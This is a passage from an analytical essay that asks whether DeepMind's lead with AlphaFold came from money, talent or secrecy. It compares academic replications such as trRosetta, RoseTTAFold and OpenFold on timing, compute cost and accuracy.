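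That is the judgement of the man who led the work, and he has an obvious reason to credit ingenuity rather than computing power. But the ablations and the modest training run both support his view. Money could still have mattered a great deal by paying for the experiments that led the team to the design.

### Secrecy, engineers and credit

AlQuraishi's 2018 explanation was mostly about how academics organised their work. He argued that the field moved on CASP's two-year cycle because groups kept their methods to themselves until the results came out. Researchers in most of machine learning shared new ideas within months, and DeepMind's small team could presumably share them every day.

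AlQuraishi's main example was the Xu and Zhang groups, which together might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. Xu's system kept only the most likely distance for each pair of amino acids and passed it to a fairly simple folding program. Zhang's system still used predictions of whether or not pairs were in contact, but it had I-TASSER, a sophisticated folding program that could also use known structures, and it was not far behind AlphaFold 1 once easier targets were included. Xu posted his distance method publicly only a few weeks before the CASP13 results, too late for other groups to use it in the contest. AlQuraishi admitted that his reasoning about a combined system was highly speculative.

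Secrecy explains DeepMind's lead in 2018 much better than its lead in 2020. DeepMind gave two talks at CASP13, and AlQuraishi later wrote that they contained enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away. Baker's and Ovchinnikov's labs were soon using trRosetta, a system very similar to AlphaFold 1. Academics therefore had the best method then known and nearly two years to improve it, but they still finished far behind in 2020. By then the important secrets were DeepMind's, and Jumper dates the first piece of AlphaFold 2 to October 2018, before the CASP13 conference.

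AlQuraishi also complained that academic labs had almost no well-paid research engineers. He attributed much of AlphaFold 1's success to the team's ability to train on large systems, which looks doubtful because the team used eight GPUs for each network. His other argument about engineering is more convincing. He guessed that half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas and half from careful engineering of the network, and he doubted that DeepMind would have found the simple ideas without testing many complicated ones quickly. Engineers who speed up experiments are valuable to a team whose ideas usually fail, because they let it test more of them.

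Academic careers also make it hard to keep such a team together. Students and postdocs leave after a few years, and they need work they can claim as their own. A postdoc who spent two years on a small part of someone else's system would have trouble getting a job. AlQuraishi saw DeepMind's 18 joint first authors as a product of incentives "wholly foreign to academia".

### The people themselves

In 2020 AlQuraishi ranked the particular people on DeepMind's team above organisation and resources as the reason for its result. He was irritated by colleagues who treated the team as an "amorphous blob", and argued that different people, even within DeepMind, would probably have produced a different result.

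DeepMind had the same parent company, incentives and public data in 2018 as in 2020, but AlphaFold 1 was less than two years ahead of the trend. One thing that changed between the two systems was the team. Jumper arrived only six months before CASP13 and took over the project shortly after it. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 34 authors, 23 of whom were not on the AlphaFold 1 paper. This gives AlQuraishi some support, but the team had also grown and had two more years of experience, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of talent from the effects of team size and time.

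By the same test, money alone is a weak explanation, since DeepMind was rich both times. Talent is a better one, but it is hard to treat as a separate cause because the project attracted it. Jumper had spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research and then completed a PhD at the University of Chicago, in a lab that studied how proteins fold. Towards the end of his PhD, he heard rumours about AlphaFold and applied to DeepMind. Academia had trained the person it needed, but he left to work on the problem with a large team at a company. In 2018, when Jumper was already at DeepMind, AlQuraishi warned drug companies that the most ambitious people in the field would now look for jobs there.

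## How quickly academic groups caught up

Academic groups with small teams and modest hardware matched AlphaFold 1 within a year and came close to AlphaFold 2 in about six months. This is evidence that building such systems didn't require a company as rich as Google. But each time DeepMind had already described at least part of its method, and finding a method that works can take far more resources than reproducing it.

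### trRosetta and the second defeat

The first strong academic response to AlphaFold 1 was trRosetta, which Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues described in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (2020). They posted a preprint on 18 November 2019, about 11 months after the CASP13 conference and two months before DeepMind published its full paper. By then DeepMind had given two talks, written a short abstract and answered questions freely at a poster session.

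The six authors came from Baker's lab in Seattle, Harvard, and two Chinese universities. Like AlphaFold 1, their network predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids. It also predicted angles describing how the two are turned relative to each other, and Baker's Rosetta software then folded the chain to fit both. They tested it on 31 free-modelling targets from CASP13, using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well two overall shapes match. A basic version that used only distances scored 0.537, below AlphaFold 1's 0.587. Better handling of the alignments raised this to 0.592, about level with AlphaFold 1, and adding the angles, which were the team's own idea, raised it to 0.625.

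The test slightly favored trRosetta. DeepMind had made its predictions blind, while Yang and colleagues worked after the contest with newer sequence databases, and they warned that they might be overstating their lead. Even so, they had clearly caught up, and with little computing power. They trained five networks for about nine days each on a single Titan RTX, a GPU made for desktop workstations. That comes to about 1,080 GPU-hours, compared with about 3,840 for AlphaFold 1 on a different GPU. They wrote that their lab had relatively little expertise in deep learning, and credited free software packages such as Google's TensorFlow with making up for it.

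Copying AlphaFold 1 was easy partly because other groups were already close to the same method. Besides Xu's system, DMPfold had also moved to predicting distances by about the time of CASP13, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*.

Baker's group entered CASP14 with a system based on trRosetta and came second. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, gives average TM-scores of 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.74 for Baker's group across 87 targets. On the 23 free-modelling targets, the scores were 0.84 and 0.61. DeepMind therefore led by 0.23 on the hardest proteins. In 2018 it had beaten the best automatic server by only about 0.10 on such targets, so its lead had grown even though the academics had learned all they could from AlphaFold 1.

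This weakens the small-field explanation, because the field had been warned. The explanation could still hold, since the number of groups hardly changed between the two contests. But then either the problem was not worth much to anyone who could pay for work on it, or people were slow to respond to a very public signal.

Academic labs expand slowly, which is at least part of the explanation. A lab can copy a method in a year with the students it has, but it would struggle to win a large grant and hire twenty people in that time. The leading lab also divided its time between prediction and other work. Between the two contests, Baker's and Ovchinnikov's labs used trRosetta to design new proteins. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi called this work groundbreaking. Spending time on design was probably sensible, but it meant that DeepMind had less competition than the list of entrants suggests.

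### RoseTTAFold, built from a conference talk

RoseTTAFold is the best test of how much outsiders could do with their own resources, because Baker's lab built it before DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method or code. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's presentation at CASP14 "barely resembled a methods talk". But *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) reports that the presentation did reveal the design's main features: raw alignments as input, attention, repeated exchange between sequences and distances, direct refinement of atomic positions, and end-to-end training.

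That description ruled out most of the designs that academics had been working on, but nobody could write a program from it alone. Baek and colleagues still had to work out how the parts should fit together, and they tried many arrangements. They first built a network with two tracks, one for the aligned sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, which did considerably better than trRosetta. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates of the chain, and let all three exchange information throughout the calculation. If the emerging shape brought two distant stretches of the chain together, for example, the network could recheck the sequences for signs that those stretches had evolved together. AlphaFold 2 mostly worked out the coordinates after it had finished processing the other two kinds of information, so the three-track design only partly copied it.

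RoseTTAFold's three-track network beat every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2, so its average TM-score was somewhere between 0.74 and 0.91. The experimental structures were already known by then, but RoseTTAFold also did well in a blind test called CAMEO, a continuous contest for automatic servers that uses structures about to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, it outperformed all the other servers, which did not include AlphaFold 2, on 69 medium and hard targets.

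RoseTTAFold was also accurate enough to be useful. Baek and colleagues used its models to solve four sets of X-ray data that experimenters had been unable to interpret using known structures. Models from trRosetta had not worked for any of the four. RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together, although the team had trained it only on single chains.

Baker's lab had its system running on CAMEO five and a half months after DeepMind announced its CASP14 result. The lab's preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* (2021), was out by 16 June, a month before DeepMind published its paper and code. The final paper has 32 authors, but many of them supplied experimental data or studied particular proteins, and the software release lists only seven people. If all seven had worked full-time from CASP14 until the system reached CAMEO,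 they would have spent a little over three person-years. DeepMind's 18 to 30 people had spent 36 to 60 person-years on AlphaFold 2. Baker's lab therefore came most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 with less than a tenth of the labour.

The RoseTTAFold team did run short of hardware. Its three-track network needed so much memory that the team could not train it on large proteins whole. Instead, the team used pairs of fragments totalling 260 amino acids, then combined the predictions for many such pairs. Baek and colleagues suggested that these limits might explain why RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, along with differences in design and DeepMind's heavier use of computing for each prediction. The extra computing probably mattered little, since DeepMind later found that its repeated runs hardly improved accuracy. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming GPU to predict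 the backbone of a typical protein, after an hour and a half of database searches.

The memory problem is the clearest sign in this episode that money was short. One of the best-known labs in the field was limiting the size of its network to fit its equipment, even though renting the chips for one of DeepMind's full training runs would have cost about $34,000. A lab that needed dozens of experimental runs would have needed much more money.

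Baker's lab was not poor either. The Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021) lists Microsoft, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, the Wellcome Trust and two US government agencies among its supporters. Before AlphaFold 2, the Schmidt Family Foundation, funded by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had already supported trRosetta.

### OpenFold and the price of an exact copy

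Building OpenFold was more a test of engineering and computing than of discovery. AlQuraishi's lab and its partners had DeepMind's full paper, the code for making predictions and the trained network. DeepMind had not released the code for training a new network or all the data it needed, so they had to rebuild both. Ahdritz and colleagues posted their results on 22 November 2022, 16 months after the AlphaFold 2 paper. They took more than twice as long as Baker's lab, despite having much more information, because they were trying to match AlphaFold 2 exactly and wanted other people to be able to retrain the system.

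They got their match. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt training data, compares the two systems on 90 protein domains from CASP15. OpenFold's mean GDT_TS was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, well within the margin of error. (AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 at CASP14 came from different proteins and a more elaborate procedure.)

*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $100,000. The Flatiron Institute, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Nvidia, Stability AI and a volunteer group called OpenBioML provided computing for the project. The final paper has 34 authors, as many as the AlphaFold 2 paper, so this was no longer the work of a typical academic lab.

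Even with those donors, the team could not repeat the run to correct a mistake. A bug removed known related structures from about three-quarters of the training examples during the first and longest phase. Ahdritz and colleagues fixed it for the later phases but called the cost of starting again prohibitive. The finished network was as accurate as AlphaFold 2 overall but worse at some tasks that depend on those related structures. The team later trained another model to completion with an improved procedure. But Jumper estimated that nine in ten ideas will fail, and a group that has to ration full runs cannot test every idea at full scale.

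An academic lab may not have to complete a training run to test a design, though, because a model can gain most of its accuracy early. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the full training time, which would cost $3,000 at the same assumed price. A lab with the right design could have seen within days that it was promising, and could have compared dozens of variants for the price of one complete run.

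OpenFold was not entirely independent of AlphaFold 2, because Ahdritz and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for about 270,000 proteins and added them to the training data. Their experiments with smaller training sets used no such predictions, which largely removes this concern. They measured accuracy by lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted distances between nearby parts of a protein match the real ones. A network trained on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, less than 8% of the experimental data, scored above 0.81 after 7,000 training steps, while one trained on all the data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000.

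AlQuraishi's finding that about 1% of the data was enough to beat AlphaFold 1 came from a network trained on 1,000 chains, which scored 0.64 against AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62. The comparison favors OpenFold because its test proteins were probably easier than CASP's. The 10,000-chain result matters more here because the Protein Data Bank held that many chains by the early 2000s, though with many near-duplicates. A shortage of known structures therefore did not hold academics back in 2018. They would still have needed modern chips and the huge sequence databases used to build alignments.

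### AlphaFold 3 and the spread of the method

By CASP15, in 2022, most of the field had stopped trying to beat AlphaFold 2 and started using it. DeepMind did not enter. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) found no single outstanding group, and most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many of them concentrated on finding more related sequences to feed into it. At CASP16, in 2024, leading groups again built on DeepMind's systems. These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold was useful, but weak evidence about whether academics could have produced it, since anyone could download it.

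In May 2024, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. At first, DeepMind offered it only through a website that limited its use. Chai Discovery, a start-up backed by OpenAI, released a rival called Chai-1 that September, before DeepMind had released any code. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% on a standard test of how small molecules sit in proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which was about as accurate and which companies could use freely. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built another version, Protenix. The OpenFold consortium, which drug and biotechnology companies help to fund, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

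Some of these groups have gone beyond copying. Boltz-2, which the MIT team built in 2025 with the drug company Recursion, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not do.

| System | Lag | What DeepMind had disclosed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta | 11 months after CASP13 | Two talks and an abstract | TM-score of 0.625, against 0.587 for AlphaFold 1 |
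| RoseTTAFold | 6 months after CASP14 | A vague talk and an abstract | Below AlphaFold 2, above all other CASP14 entries |
| OpenFold | 16 months after the AlphaFold 2 paper | Full paper, prediction code and trained network | GDT_TS of 73.8, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 |
| Chai-1 | 4 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Full paper | 77% success, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | 6 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Full paper | Close to AlphaFold 3 |

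The short lags after AlphaFold 3 are weak evidence about the field in 2018. By 2024 investors, a large technology company and drug companies were paying for this work, and hundreds of people had spent three years studying AlphaFold 2's code. The new money fits the idea that there had been too little before, but companies may have been responding to a better product. The money arrived when the systems began to predict something that drug companies could use directly. Scientific American notes that DeepMind made the AlphaFold 3 network available for academic research, and those terms gave drug companies a reason to want a substitute.

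Enough groups outside DeepMind now do this work that the company's departure caused little alarm. When news broke in 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, Moult said he did not expect any serious effect on the usefulness of its work, "because other people are now doing it, too". Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped develop co-evolution methods, said she would have done the same in DeepMind's place. According to the company, many of the staff had moved more than a year earlier, so the field had already been managing without them. Moult also pointed out that some problems are far from solved, such as predicting how a protein switches between several shapes. Solving those first would be a much harder test for the groups that copied AlphaFold.

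### Copying and discovering

Baker's lab came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in six months with RoseTTAFold. This shows that the data, chips and skilled people needed to build such a system were available outside DeepMind. The lab could not have come so close so quickly if AlphaFold 2 had depended on enormous computing power or secret data.

It is much harder to say whether the same lab, with the same money, would have found the method first. In 2020, before anyone had copied AlphaFold 2, AlQuraishi distinguished engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need, however much work remains, from scientific problems, where nobody knows the path and finding it may take a year or a century. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of what was left of structure prediction from a scientific problem into an engineering one, and RoseTTAFold soon supported his view.

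Jumper's failure rate gives a rough idea of how much that change is worth. Suppose that every attempt at a new design costs the same and one in ten works. Finding a working design then takes ten attempts on average, so a lab that already knows which one worked could copy it for a tenth of the money. RoseTTAFold took close to a tenth of the labour DeepMind used, though the match is partly luck, since the headcounts are approximate and RoseTTAFold was less accurate. We would therefore expect fast copying from a field with plenty of money, but also from one that had far too little to pay for the search.

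The history of Baker's lab helps somewhat to separate these cases. The lab had trRosetta by late 2019 and was still using a version of it at CASP14, but six months after DeepMind's talk it had a far better method. Its budget probably changed little in those six months, but it had new information, which suggests that a lack of ideas had limited it more than a lack of money. Its priorities may also have changed, since losing so badly is a good reason to drop other projects. And with a much larger budget in 2018, the lab might have tried enough designs to find the right one itself.

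OpenFold's training runs show how easily someone could have missed the right design. With DeepMind's original training procedure, some runs got stuck at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35, a very poor score, but suddenly jumped above 0.8 if the team let them continue for long enough. Ahdritz and colleagues could not tell whether this was a bug in their code or a property of AlphaFold 2. They knew the design worked, so they had good reason to keep looking for the problem, and they later found a small change that prevented it. A student who had thought of the same network in 2019 and saw it stuck at 0.3 would probably have given up on it.
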